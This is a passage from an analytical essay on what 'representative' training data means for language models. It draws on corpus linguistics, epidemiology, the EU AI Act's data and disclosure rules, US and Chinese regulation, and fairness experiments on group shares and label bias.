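Another company's users may want something different. Anthropic's Economic Index put computing and mathematical tasks at 36% of conversations with its chatbot Claude in August 2025. A developer who releases a model for anyone to download may never learn what people do with it.

Matching a corpus to a model's users is also circular. If a model answers badly in Amharic, people stop asking it questions in Amharic. Few Amharic requests then appear in the logs, and a developer who follows the logs collects little Amharic text for the next model. Counting requests also gives a question about chest pain the same weight as a request for a limerick.

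A developer can give the chest pain more weight, but the corpus is then no longer meant to represent usage. In *Measuring GEO Visibility*, a survey of how companies measure whether chatbots cite them, Martinez (2026) distinguishes a "usage estimate", which weights situations by how often they occur, from a "strategic panel". The panel weights situations by how much someone thinks they matter. Martinez considers both legitimate, as long as nobody presents the panel as an estimate of usage.

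The weights given to different kinds of request can decide which system looks better. In a hypothetical example from Martinez, system A succeeds on 30% of open-ended requests and 90% of requests to verify something the user has named, while system B succeeds on 50% and 60%. If λ is the share of open-ended requests, A scores 0.90 − 0.60λ and B scores 0.60 − 0.10λ, so B is ahead once λ exceeds 0.6. The same arithmetic would apply to two models trained on different corpora. A developer could rank them without settling the weights only if one model did better on every kind of request. Martinez also took published results for three sets of search queries and showed that AI-generated answers appeared at a rate of 39.7% under one weighting of the sets and 70.5% under another.

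### How linguists set their shares

Corpus linguists faced this problem decades before developers of language models did. Some made it easier by choosing a small population to represent. The Brown corpus, for example, was a sample of written English published in the United States in 1961. The textbook chapter *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling* gives the corpus's sampling frame as a list of the books and periodicals in two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island.

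The compilers of the British National Corpus wanted a much broader "microcosm" of current British English. Their 1991 list of planned uses ranged from dictionaries and language teaching to artificial intelligence, so they knew little more than today's AI developers do about how people would use the result. They aimed for the written part to be 75% informative and 25% imaginative texts and, separately, for 60% of it to come from books, 30% from periodicals and 10% from other sources.

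The British National Corpus guide explains why the compilers chose the proportions they did. Catalogues suggested that imaginative writing made up well under 25% of what British publishers produced, but the compilers gave it a larger share because of literature's cultural influence. They agreed that an ideal corpus would contain a high proportion of speech, but limited it to about 10% because recording and transcribing speech cost so much more than acquiring text. A developer's data mixture probably also contains some shares set by judgments about importance and others set by budget, usually without an explanation.

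Whether the written part of the finished corpus meets the compilers' target of 25% imaginative writing also depends on what is counted. Imaginative writing makes up about 15% of its texts, 19% of its words and 27% of its sentences. The share of sentences is presumably highest because novels contain a lot of dialogue in short sentences.

In 1993 the linguist Douglas Biber argued that compilers should worry less about the share of each kind of text and more about variety. He defined a sample as representative to the extent that it "includes the full range of variability in a population", both situational and linguistic. *Situational* variety covers the circumstances in which people use language, such as whether they are speaking or writing, in public or in private, to inform or to entertain. *Linguistic* variety is how words and constructions are distributed within and across texts. The compiler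 first selects texts by situation, because selecting them by grammar would fix in advance what the corpus is supposed to reveal. The compiler then measures the linguistic variety of this first version to decide what to add.

Biber rejected proportionality for general corpora on practical grounds, because linguists would learn little from a corpus made up mostly of similar conversations. Biber estimated that a corpus proportional to what people produce would be about 90% conversation and 3% letters and notes, leaving 7% for newspapers, novels, lectures, academic articles and everything else.

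Tamás Váradi criticised this proposal in *Corpus Linguistics*. He argued that Biber had kept the word "representative" but changed its meaning, so that a compiler could call a corpus representative by relying on a subjective sense of which texts were important. His objection to the use of the word is fair, since Biber's standard is coverage of situations and not proportionality, but it doesn't show that linguists were wrong to want coverage.

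The compilers of the successor corpus, the British National Corpus 2014, sided with Biber. Brezina, Hawtin and McEnery (2021) explain in *The Written British National Corpus 2014* that they gave travel blogs their own category because, if all blogs had shared one, travel blogs could have been included or left out by chance. They call the result "a linguistic, not a sociological, sample", meaning that it can show the main features of British English without reflecting everything that goes on in British society. Developers who call a training corpus representative rarely say which kind of sample they mean.

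### Text as people write it or as they read it

Few people write for publication but many read what is published, so a library is a much better sample of what people read than of what they write. The compilers of the British National Corpus tried to take account of both. They drew half of the books at random from a catalogue of books in print, and chose the rest partly from bestseller lists, literary prizes and records of library loans. They did not follow sales figures strictly, because a few titles would have crowded out everything else, and they took no more than 120,000 words from any one bestselling author.

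Leech (2007), in *New resources, or just better old ones?*, suggested a single unit for production and reception, the "atomic communicative event". One event is one person receiving a piece of language, so a remark to a friend counts once and a radio programme with a million listeners counts a million times. A text's weight is proportional to its number of receivers, though Leech conceded that nobody knows this number for most texts.

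Others would count only production. In *Corpora and Representativeness*, the introduction to a journal issue, Raineri and Debras (2019) report that all the contributors who took a position favoured this approach. One reason was that popular texts contain a lot of deliberately unusual language, which readers recognise as unusual and don't adopt. Another was that sampling by reception lets a few individuals represent everyone.

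Developers of training corpora take a side in this dispute, knowingly or not, whenever they remove duplicates. If five hundred newspapers print the same agency report, the number of copies is a rough sign of how many people read it. A developer who keeps only one copy is counting how often the report was written, which was once. That seems right for a model that has to understand what ordinary people type, but it discards useful evidence for a model that has to know which events most people have heard of.

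Leech responded to the missing figures by treating representativeness as a matter of degree, so that compilers can work towards it without proving that they have reached it. In an interview that Viana, Zyngier and Barnbrook published, he preferred the word "representativity", because it allows one corpus to be more representative than another. A developer can sensibly describe improvements this way, but must still specify the population, just as for an all-or-nothing claim. If the developer in the three-language world repeats the text in C, the corpus becomes more representative of speakers and less representative of existing text. Without figures for the population, even a claim of degree rests largely on intuition, and *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling* calls claims that a corpus is balanced "largely an act of faith".

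### The case against representative samples

Some scientists think the effort to make samples representative is often misplaced. *Why representativeness should be avoided* (Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch, 2013) argues that epidemiologists overvalue representativeness, because finding out how something works is a different task from describing a particular population. For example, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed British doctors and showed that the smokers among them died more often of lung cancer. Doctors were not representative of the British population, but there was little reason to think that tobacco affected their lungs differently.

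A representative sample can even hide the effect a scientist is looking for. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points in people under 50 and raises it by ten points in people 50 and over. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, the average effect is zero. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* attributes to Rothman and colleagues the similar argument that several unrepresentative samples, one for each age group, may show an effect that disappears when researchers pool them.

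Andreas Stang and Karl-Heinz Jöckel replied by defending representative samples for studying differences between subgroups. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) rejected this defence in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*, and a simple calculation supports them. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a representative sample of 10,000 people contains about 100 of its members. Sampling 5,000 people from the group and 5,000 from outside it would make the estimate of the difference between them about five times as precise, if both groups vary equally.

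Other replies focused more on research practice. Elwood (2013) argued that a study's design should follow from a clear understanding of its objectives. Nohr and Olsen (2013) cited the National Children's Study, a huge American project, as evidence that the dispute had serious consequences for the cost of research, and warned that good advice on design requires more than knowledge of sampling theory.

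Some questions need a representative sample. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* gives the example of a health service that wants to know how many people in its area have type 2 diabetes. The sample needs the same mix of groups as the population, but often nobody has recorded the groups that matter.

The argument of Rothman and colleagues also depends on the assumption that whatever is being studied works the same way in the people studied as in everyone else. Zhao describes a disagreement over this in psychology. Some researchers have reported that people in certain cultures do not see the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, but others dispute the finding. The economist Simon Gächter defended the use of students as subjects by arguing that economic theories are meant to describe everyone, so any group of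 people can be used to test them.

Selection can also create patterns that look like facts about the world. Suppose newspapers write about a restaurant only if its food is superb or has poisoned someone. Someone who knew restaurants only from newspapers would conclude that mediocre ones are dangerous, even if quality and poisoning were unrelated. An unrepresentative sample is reliable for learning how things work only if the selection did not produce the pattern being learned.

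### Grammar, physics and opinions

A language model learns both kinds of thing from the same corpus, so the epidemiologists' argument covers some of its abilities and not others.

Biber found that common grammatical features occur at quite stable rates, so extracts of about 2,000 words are usually long enough to study them, though rare features need more. A model could probably learn that English verbs agree with their subjects from almost any large collection of English text. But a large collection is enough only within one variety of the language. Many people in Scotland say that a car "needs washed". A model trained only on edited prose from London would be likely to treat this as a mistake, and adding more prose from London would not correct it.

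The case for selecting sources is even stronger for physics. Objects fall the same way in every country, and a shelf of good textbooks teaches more about motion than a proportional sample of everything people have written on the subject, much of which is wrong. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what an author wrote, whether or not the author was right. A developer who wants correct physics therefore has good reason to select for correct authors, which rules out representativeness in the sense of an absence of selective forces. Representation still matters when the model has to explain the physics, since a twelve-year-old in Mozambique needs the explanation in a language and at a level that the textbooks may not cover.

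The share of Brazilians who support a policy is a fact about a population, but the share of Brazilian web pages that support it mostly reflects who writes web pages. A model trained on a lopsided corpus can still repeat the result of a good poll that it found in a single news article. The imbalance becomes a problem when no such poll exists and the model infers public opinion from the mix of text it has read, or when a user asks it to answer as a typical Brazilian would. If the user only wants to hear the main arguments on each side, the corpus has to include those arguments, but not in proportion to their support.

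Many requests fall between physics questions, which have the same answer everywhere, and polling questions, whose answers depend on who is asked. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance was the largest category of requests, and it includes questions such as how to ask an employer for a raise or what to bring to a funeral. These questions have good answers, but the answers vary from place to place. A model trained mostly on American advice may give that advice to someone in Osaka as confidently as it answers a physics question.

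## Working out what the law asks

Legislators who ask for representative data must decide, as developers must, what "representative" means and which population the data should represent. In the AI Act of 2024, the European Union's legislators came close to specifying that population for systems with a specific purpose, but they asked for something different from developers of general-purpose models.

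### Article 10, phrase by phrase

Article 10 of the Act applies to *high-risk* AI systems. Some are part of regulated products, such as medical scanners, and others have sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The article, as set out in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), requires data for training, validation (choosing between versions of a model) and testing to be relevant and "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The provider must judge all of this "in view of the intended purpose".

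The phrase about purpose matters most because the purpose helps the provider identify the population the data should represent. The next sentence of the article comes close to specifying that population by requiring the data to have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the people "in relation to whom" the provider intends the system to be used. For a hiring tool, those people are the applicants, not the recruiters who use it, even though most applicants will never see the tool.

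"Sufficiently" makes representativeness a matter of degree, but the Act sets no threshold. The softer phrase, "to the best extent possible", seems to apply only to whether the data is free of errors and complete. A provider can argue that it did its best if it missed a few typing mistakes, but probably not if it couldn't find enough CVs from disabled applicants, because paragraph 2 requires providers to identify gaps in the data that "prevent compliance" and work out how to close them.

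The text of the AI Act doesn't settle whether "representative" means proportionality or coverage. Aviation regulators use the same two words as the Act, "complete" for coverage and "representative" for proportionality. If the Act uses them the same way, "representative" means proportionality. But "complete" may mean only that no fields are blank, in which case "representative" has to mean both. Paragraph 4 is some evidence for coverage, since it requires data to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Paragraph 3 also lets a provider meet the standard with several data sets combined, so a set with few older applicants is acceptable if another set includes them.

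The article requires providers to keep track of how their data were selected, but it does not require an absence of selective forces. Under paragraph 2, they must have suitable practices for recording where data came from, examining likely biases, and stating their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". That last duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to write down the population their data should represent.

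Recital 67, part of the preamble used to interpret the Act, repeats the main phrases and extends them to labels, such as a past recruiter's judgment of a CV. It also warns of feedback loops. If a tool shortlists few women for engineering jobs, the employer's records will show few women hired, and a later tool trained on those records will be even less likely to shortlist them.

### A general-purpose model inside a hiring tool

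Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model that it rents. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), some of them at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examine this case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. In their design, the software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, scores each applicant against the job, and ranks the applicants for a recruiter, who makes the decision. The company writes instructions for the model but does no training.

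Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for its compliance. Under paragraph 6 of Article 10, when providers develop a system without techniques that involve training models, the data rules apply only to the *testing* data. Punzi and colleagues treat the hiring tool as such a system, and every question about data quality in their compliance checklist concerns test data. On this reading, the company has to show that the few thousand CVs in the test are sufficiently representative of job applicants, but not that the model's pretraining corpus is, even though those trillions of tokens shaped how the model processes a CV.

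A regulator could instead read paragraph 6 to mean that the tool's development did involve training, because the tool contains a trained model. That reading would make the company vouch for a corpus it has never seen, which may be why Punzi and colleagues don't adopt it. If the company trains the model further on its own past hiring decisions, those decisions are training data and Article 10 applies to them. Whether the rule covers the model's original corpus could also depend on who sells the tool. If the model's developer sells it, the developer has the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, as Punzi and colleagues note, and would find it harder to argue that no training was involved.

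#### Testing for both senses at once

The checklist includes separate questions about coverage and proportionality. One is whether the test data are diverse enough, across sex, age, ethnicity, disability and type of job, to show whether the tool works worse for some people. Another is whether each group's share is "proportionate to the actual or expected applicant pool". A provider will have difficulty satisfying both with a simple sample.

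Suppose 2% of qualified applicants are blind, and the provider tests the tool on 2,000 of them in total. A proportional test set contains 40 blind people. If the tool wrongly rejects 8 of them, the error rate is 20%, with a margin of about 12 percentage points. If the rate for everyone else is 12%, the provider can't tell whether the tool treats blind applicants worse or the difference is due to chance. With 400 blind applicants and the same error rate, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the difference is clear, but the test set no longer resembles the applicant pool.

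The provider can use the pollster's remedy here. It can test 400 blind applicants and 1,600 others, report each group's error rate separately, and calculate the overall rate with a weight of 0.1 for each blind applicant and 1.225 for each of the others. The phrase "appropriate statistical properties" is loose enough to allow this. The remedy works because the provider has a list of applicants and a fair idea of who is in the pool, while the developer of a pretraining corpus has no equivalent of either.

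Even when the provider knows the applicant pool, it may be the wrong target. An employer that has discouraged older people from applying for years will have few older applicants, and a test set that matches the pool will also contain few. Punzi and colleagues include questions about whether past under-representation has shaped the data, but the Act doesn't specify whether the provider should match the applicants the employer gets or those it would get if it recruited fairly.

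Like a corpus, a test set can match each feature separately and still miss the combinations. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that looks for skin cancer in photographs of moles. A test set balanced by sex and by ethnicity may still reveal little about how well the software works for Black women. They also point out that a collection often has several photographs of one patient, so the developer has to decide whether to divide it by photograph or by patient. The developer of a hiring tool faces the same choice, since one person may have applied for thirty jobs.

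#### What the company can't find out

A good test shows the company that its tool undervalues, say, Romanian vocational diplomas, but not whether the training data contained too little about them or mostly disparaging things, so it gives little guidance on how to fix the problem. To learn the cause, the company needs information from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues report that the law entitles it only to high-level documentation, and that developers can withhold further detail on grounds of trade secrecy. The Act directs the two companies to fill the gap with a written agreement, and encourages the EU's AI Office to draft voluntary terms for one. The AI Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. A small firm that rents a model from one of the world's largest companies is in a poor position to draft its own terms.

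### What providers of general-purpose models owe

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system on them. It requires three documents that describe the training data, each for a different reader. *Annex XI* has the longest list of what any of them must contain.

| Document | Reader | What it covers about data |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities | Type and provenance; cleaning and filtering; number of data points and main characteristics; how the provider obtained and selected the data; how it detects unsuitable sources and identifiable biases |
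| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | A high-level account of how the provider developed the model and where the data came from |
| Public summary | Everyone | Whatever the European Commission's template requires |

Annex XI covers how training data were selected. An official who receives a full answer, which the public never sees, could learn which sources a provider used, what its quality filter removed and how it looked for bias. Those details are most of what anyone would need to judge a claim that no selective force was at work. But a provider only has to describe its "methods to detect identifiable biases", and only "where applicable". The annex sets no limit on how biased the data may be and doesn't require the provider to correct any bias it finds.

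The public sees the summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that every provider must use, including those that release their models openly. It covers all stages of training, from pretraining to post-training. Three of its boxes bear on representativeness:

- Languages: the provider describes the languages in the data, "focusing in particular on EU official languages".
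- Other characteristics: the provider describes national, regional or demographic features where the information is "readily available", and only as far as it is relevant and practicable.
- Crawled text: for pages that the provider collected itself, it describes the kinds of websites and their geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics.

The first of these could produce a summary with more detail on Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, than on Bengali, which has more than 200 million. That is reasonable for a European law, but the summary's emphasis may not match that of the corpus. The second lets a provider write very little if it never gathered the information, so a provider that has studied the make-up of its corpus has more to disclose than one that hasn't.

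According to the notice, providers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources". They give the total amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which is one billion to ten trillion tokens. The six-trillion-token mix for Olmo 3 would fall in the same range as a corpus three thousand times smaller. Providers also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much text each supplied (small companies list a smaller share). That list can be long and informative, but it doesn't show how much text came from each domain, and a language whose text is scattered over many small sites may hardly appear on it. The list has to cover text, images and other media "in a representative manner", but the Commission doesn't explain what that means.

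The developer of the three-language corpus could complete the form by naming A, B and C. A reader would learn that the corpus contains some text in each, but not whether the shares are 90, 9 and 1 percent or 50, 30 and 20 percent. The Commission nevertheless hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of its data, and will take steps against discrimination or in support of linguistic and cultural diversity. The summary might help them assess, at least roughly, which languages the data covers, but they can't use it to assess proportionality because developers don't have to report proportions on the form.

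Article 53 therefore requires providers to disclose information about their training data, but it doesn't require that data to be representative. A provider could report that its corpus is 97% English and mostly American, and the article wouldn't oblige it to change anything in the corpus. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. This might lead one of them to examine its data, but the duty concerns harm rather than the make-up of a corpus.

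The duty to disclose is enforceable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of new models have had to publish summaries since 2 August 2025, and those with older models have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that fail to comply.

### Where the rules stand

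The provisions on high-risk systems do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments that came into force in the summer of 2026, gives the new dates. The duties for the listed uses, including recruitment, will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems in regulated products will begin on 2 August 2028. A hiring tool already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, the only one of these duties in force for training data is the disclosure duty on general-purpose models.

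#### Sensitive data

The same amendments make it easier to check data for bias. A provider can't count the blind applicants in a test set without knowing who is blind, but EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. As Davenport explains, they may use such data to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary, if other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) would not work, and if they protect the data, do not share it with other parties and delete it afterwards.

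Orrick reports that the amendments extend this permission to AI models and to systems that are not high-risk. They keep the strict necessity test and do not require anyone to look for bias. The developer of a general-purpose model can now use the permission to examine a corpus. It will probably help most with post-training, where the developer can ask annotators about themselves. Most web pages do not record the author's religion or ethnicity, and if a developer guessed these from names or writing style, its results would reflect its guesses as well as the corpus.

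#### The draft standard

A European standard may eventually supply the measures that Article 10 lacks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, and Davenport convenes its working group on engineering. One of the group's drafts, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of data sets. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the project by the German standards body DIN, states that the document will define "metrics and methodology" for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training and test data.

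The work has gone slowly. DIN dates the start of the project to September 2024. In June 2025 Davenport presented an outline covering a data set from planning to retirement, and appealed for more contributors. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European trade union confederation helps to produce, reports that experts went through the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026. They hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, still listed prEN 18284 as under development. On 28 October, a CEN-CENELEC (2026) news item described the AI Act standards in general as on the "final stretch" before publication.

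The last steps toward publishing a standard are uncertain. A draft on quality management, from the same family of standards, failed its vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, yet by July Luxembourg's data sheet listed it as published. The standards bodies have also shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, and that the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Europe's first official measure of representativeness could therefore appear before the committee has answered known objections.

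Even once published, the standard will have legal effect only if the European Commission finds that it reflects the Act accurately and has a reference to it published in the EU's *Official Journal*. A provider that follows the standard will then be presumed to comply with the law. Providers may still choose another method and defend it.

The committee faced this problem when it surveyed its members about diversity in 2025 and received 146 replies from 195 eligible people. ETUC's newsletter warns that the "representativeness cannot be fully guaranteed". A response rate of three quarters is high by the standards of modern polling, so the warning makes sense only if "representative" means more than covering a large share of the population. The newsletter doesn't explain what else it means.

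### Who decides what is sufficient

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such open wording is sensible or evasive. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examine this question for Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Most of their argument also applies to "sufficiently representative".

One argument for open wording is that EU product laws set the result a manufacturer must achieve and leave the technical means to standards, so that legislators don't have to rewrite the law whenever the technology changes. A manufacturer could also meet a single required figure with a poor product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an app said to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, software that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

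Representativeness has the same weakness. Suppose the law adopted the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the suggested limit of 0.05 for an excellent match. Take a group that makes up 1% of applicants but only 0.1% of the test data, and treat everyone else as a second group. The divergence is

0.01 log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

The data would pass easily, even though it contained only a tenth of the group's proper share. A test of 2,000 applicants would include 2 people from the group instead of 20.

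The case against is that providers decide what the test is and also judge whether they pass it. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. They choose the population, the groups and the threshold, and an outside inspector may lack the access or the staff to reconstruct those choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards will solve this, because standards committees tend to avoid hard questions of value. They expect the standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and leave the central decisions to providers and, later, to enforcement agencies. EU practice also requires a law's wording to be precise enough for authorities to apply it without a standard. The researchers question whether an approach that worked for lifts and machinery will work for statistical systems. Davenport says his committee has not tried to standardise the same article's exception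 for sensitive data, partly because nobody knew how to standardise "strictly necessary".

For high-risk systems, the flexible reading seems defensible. A hiring tool has a purpose and a pool of applicants, and paragraph 2 requires the provider to state what its data are supposed to represent. An inspector can compare that statement with the data and object if the provider has chosen an unreasonably convenient population. But the flexibility would let the provider justify any data if it wrote the statement after seeing the results, or kept it so vague that no data could contradict it. The phrase would fail for a different reason if applied to a pretraining corpus, because data can be "sufficiently" representative only for some purpose, and a general-purpose model has no intended purpose.

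### Federal purchasing in the United States

The United States has addressed the matter through federal purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The other is "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

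The second principle resembles an absence of selective forces, but with two differences. It concerns what the model writes and not what the developer trained it on, and it covers only *intentional* influence. A developer whose web crawl happens to lean towards one party has not obviously broken it. A developer who notices the lean and reweights the corpus to correct it has made a deliberate choice about viewpoints, and might have more explaining to do. So might one who followed Grieve and colleagues' suggestion of giving extra weight to the language of disadvantaged groups. (Whether a model can be neutral between viewpoints at all is a separate question.)

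The White House budget office issued its instructions to agencies in memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025. Agencies are to obtain documents such as the developer's acceptable use policy and a "card" that summarises the model, the system or its data, and to give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The order itself lets vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions they give the model. Like the EU's rules for general-purpose models, these requirements are mostly about disclosure. They apply only to vendors that want to sell to the government, and neither the order nor the memorandum requires a training corpus to match any population.

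### China's rules on training data

China regulates training data directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires providers to take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 4 requires them to prevent discrimination when they select the data and to uphold "core socialist values".

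The Measures don't define diversity, but a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 is more specific. A provider should draw on several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or images, and should combine any foreign sources sensibly with domestic ones. This is a form of coverage in which the groups are sources, so a provider could achieve it with a dozen newspapers that all express the same views. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

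The same 2024 document also requires providers to select sources by content. They must check each source before collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, categories that include certain political content. If 6,000 of a forum's 100,000 posts fall into these categories, the provider has to leave out the whole forum, including the 94,000 posts about cooking and football. The provider can truthfully say that the resulting corpus has diverse sources, but not that it was selected without regard to viewpoint. If people who hold a forbidden opinion also tend to share a dialect or a region, the rule will unintentionally reduce the share of text from that dialect or region too.

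## Deciding which differences in the data matter to the model

A rule like China's can unintentionally lower a dialect's share of a corpus. Whether that matters depends on how it changes the model's behaviour. Every corpus differs from its target population in countless ways, most of them harmless. Having too many documents written on Tuesdays, for example, would harm nobody. A claim of representativeness is worth making only about features that change the model's behaviour. The best way to find those features is to change the training data, keep everything else fixed, and test the resulting models.

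### How a group's error depends on its data

In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues proposed a formula for how often a model goes wrong on one group of people or items. If *n* is the total number of training examples and n<sub>g</sub> is the number from group *g*, the group's error is approximately

σ<sub>g</sub>² / n<sub>g</sub><sup>p</sup> + τ<sub>g</sub>² / n<sup>q</sup> + δ<sub>g</sub>.

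Only examples from the group itself reduce the first term, examples from any group reduce the second, and no amount of data reduces the third. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how quickly the first two terms shrink. For a language model, errors in Portuguese spelling would belong mostly to the first term, since the model has to learn spelling from Portuguese text, and errors in arithmetic would belong mostly to the second.

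Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples from group A and 9,000 from group B, in proportion to the population. Let σ be the same for both groups and let *p* be ½. If the developer replaces one B example with an A example, the total stays the same, A's error falls, and B's rises. A's error falls 27 times as much, because (9,000/1,000)<sup>1.5</sup> = 27. B has nine times as many people, but the benefit to the population as a whole is still three times the cost. In general, a swap from B to A lowers the average error as long as

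γ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>² / n<sub>A</sub><sup>p+1</sup> > γ<sub>B</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>² / n<sub>B</sub><sup>p+1</sup>,

where γ is a group's share of the population. Here the swaps stop paying when A makes up about 19% of the data, nearly twice its share of the population. (A developer who can add A examples without removing any B examples harms nobody, according to the formula, but most developers have a fixed training budget.)

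Each group's best share is proportional to (γ<sub>g</sub>σ<sub>g</sub>²)<sup>1/(p+1)</sup>. In the three-language world, 50, 30 and 20 percent of people speak A, B and C. If *p* is ½ and the languages are equally hard to learn, their best shares of the corpus would be about 44, 32 and 24 percent.

Neyman's case for proportional sampling was about estimating averages, and it is weaker for a model that makes predictions for individual people. An error about 1% of the population shifts a national average by only a hundredth of the error's size, but each member of that 1% gets a prediction with the full error. Small groups should therefore get more than a proportional share of the data, even if the developer cares only about the average user.

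#### How well the formula fits

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, and the results varied a good deal. In one task, a model had to decide whether a picture showed something that travels by air or on land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. Each group's error depended almost entirely on its own number of pictures, and doubling that number cut the error by about 30%, so adding pictures of planes apparently does little to help a model classify birds. But for predicting a reader's rating of a book from the review, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the same genre. The total also mattered more for predicting who would complete an online course and who earned over $50,000.

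In most of these datasets, the average error hardly changed as the groups' shares of the training data varied over a wide middle range, but each group's error could change considerably. A developer who looks only at the average may therefore see no reason to prefer one mixture to another.

The formula is better for explaining results than for setting each group's share of the data. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, then used it to recommend the mix of genres in a new set of 40,000 that would minimise error on whichever genre had the higher error. Over ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. They also tried giving more weight to examples from a small group instead of collecting more of them. Weighting helped most when the group's share was tiny, but it helped less than improving the mixture did, and it made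 predictions of book ratings worse. Showing a model the same few documents many times would probably also help less than adding new ones.

#### When the population changes

In Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's census experiment, training on the coverage sample instead of the proportional one made predictions for Californians less accurate overall but fairer by two measures. The larger improvement was in the gap between the predicted incomes of Native Americans and those of everyone, which fell from 0.24 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the predictions for the two became more alike, but not that those for Native Americans became more accurate. The other measure, which takes account of people's actual incomes, improved less.

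They then tested the California models on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The coverage model was more accurate in 41 of the 50, and its error was about 4% lower on average. They found the same pattern with models trained on Massachusetts data. A proportional sample assumes that the people who use the model will resemble the people in the data, and coverage helps protect against that assumption being wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know who its users will be in two years, and so has more reason than most to choose coverage.

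### When too few examples are not the problem

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the common belief that models treat a group badly because the training data contain too few of its members. They removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data in seven datasets, including census records, loan applications and chest X-rays, and left the test data unchanged. Their main measure was the gap between two groups in how often the model recognised positive cases, such as people who earned over $50,000.

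In five of eight comparisons between groups, the gap did not change significantly even after the researchers removed one group entirely. It grew in two and shrank in one. In census data, removing 80% of the women raised the gap between men and women only from 0.08 to 0.09, though removing all of them raised it to 0.21. Some gaps were already large before the researchers removed any records, such as the gap of 0.36 between married and unmarried people in the same data.

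False labels did far more harm. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap rose to 0.21, the same as when they left every woman out. Relabelling all the high-earning women raised it to 0.55. In the chest X-rays, relabelling a fifth of the positive cases raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.09, and relabelling all of them raised it to 0.48.

The damage was worst in datasets with strong *proxies*, features that indicate who belongs to a group without stating it. If a model can infer from someone's occupation and working hours that she is probably a woman, it can learn to apply the false labels only to women. Where proxies were weak, as in data on reoffending, even relabelling every positive case produced no significant change in the gap.

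Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two problems. When a fifth of the positive labels were false, six of the eight comparisons showed a smaller gap if the group was left out altogether than if it was included. The difference clearly exceeded the variation between training runs in only one of those six, so this is weak evidence for leaving anyone out. It is better evidence that adding data about a group may not help if the data are wrong.

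A false or contemptuous sentence about a group is the closest equivalent in a pretraining corpus to a false label. A developer could raise the share of text about Roma people by adding police reports and hostile comment threads. The corpus might then mention them in proportion to their numbers, but the model would probably describe them less fairly than before.

#### Predicting which groups need their own data

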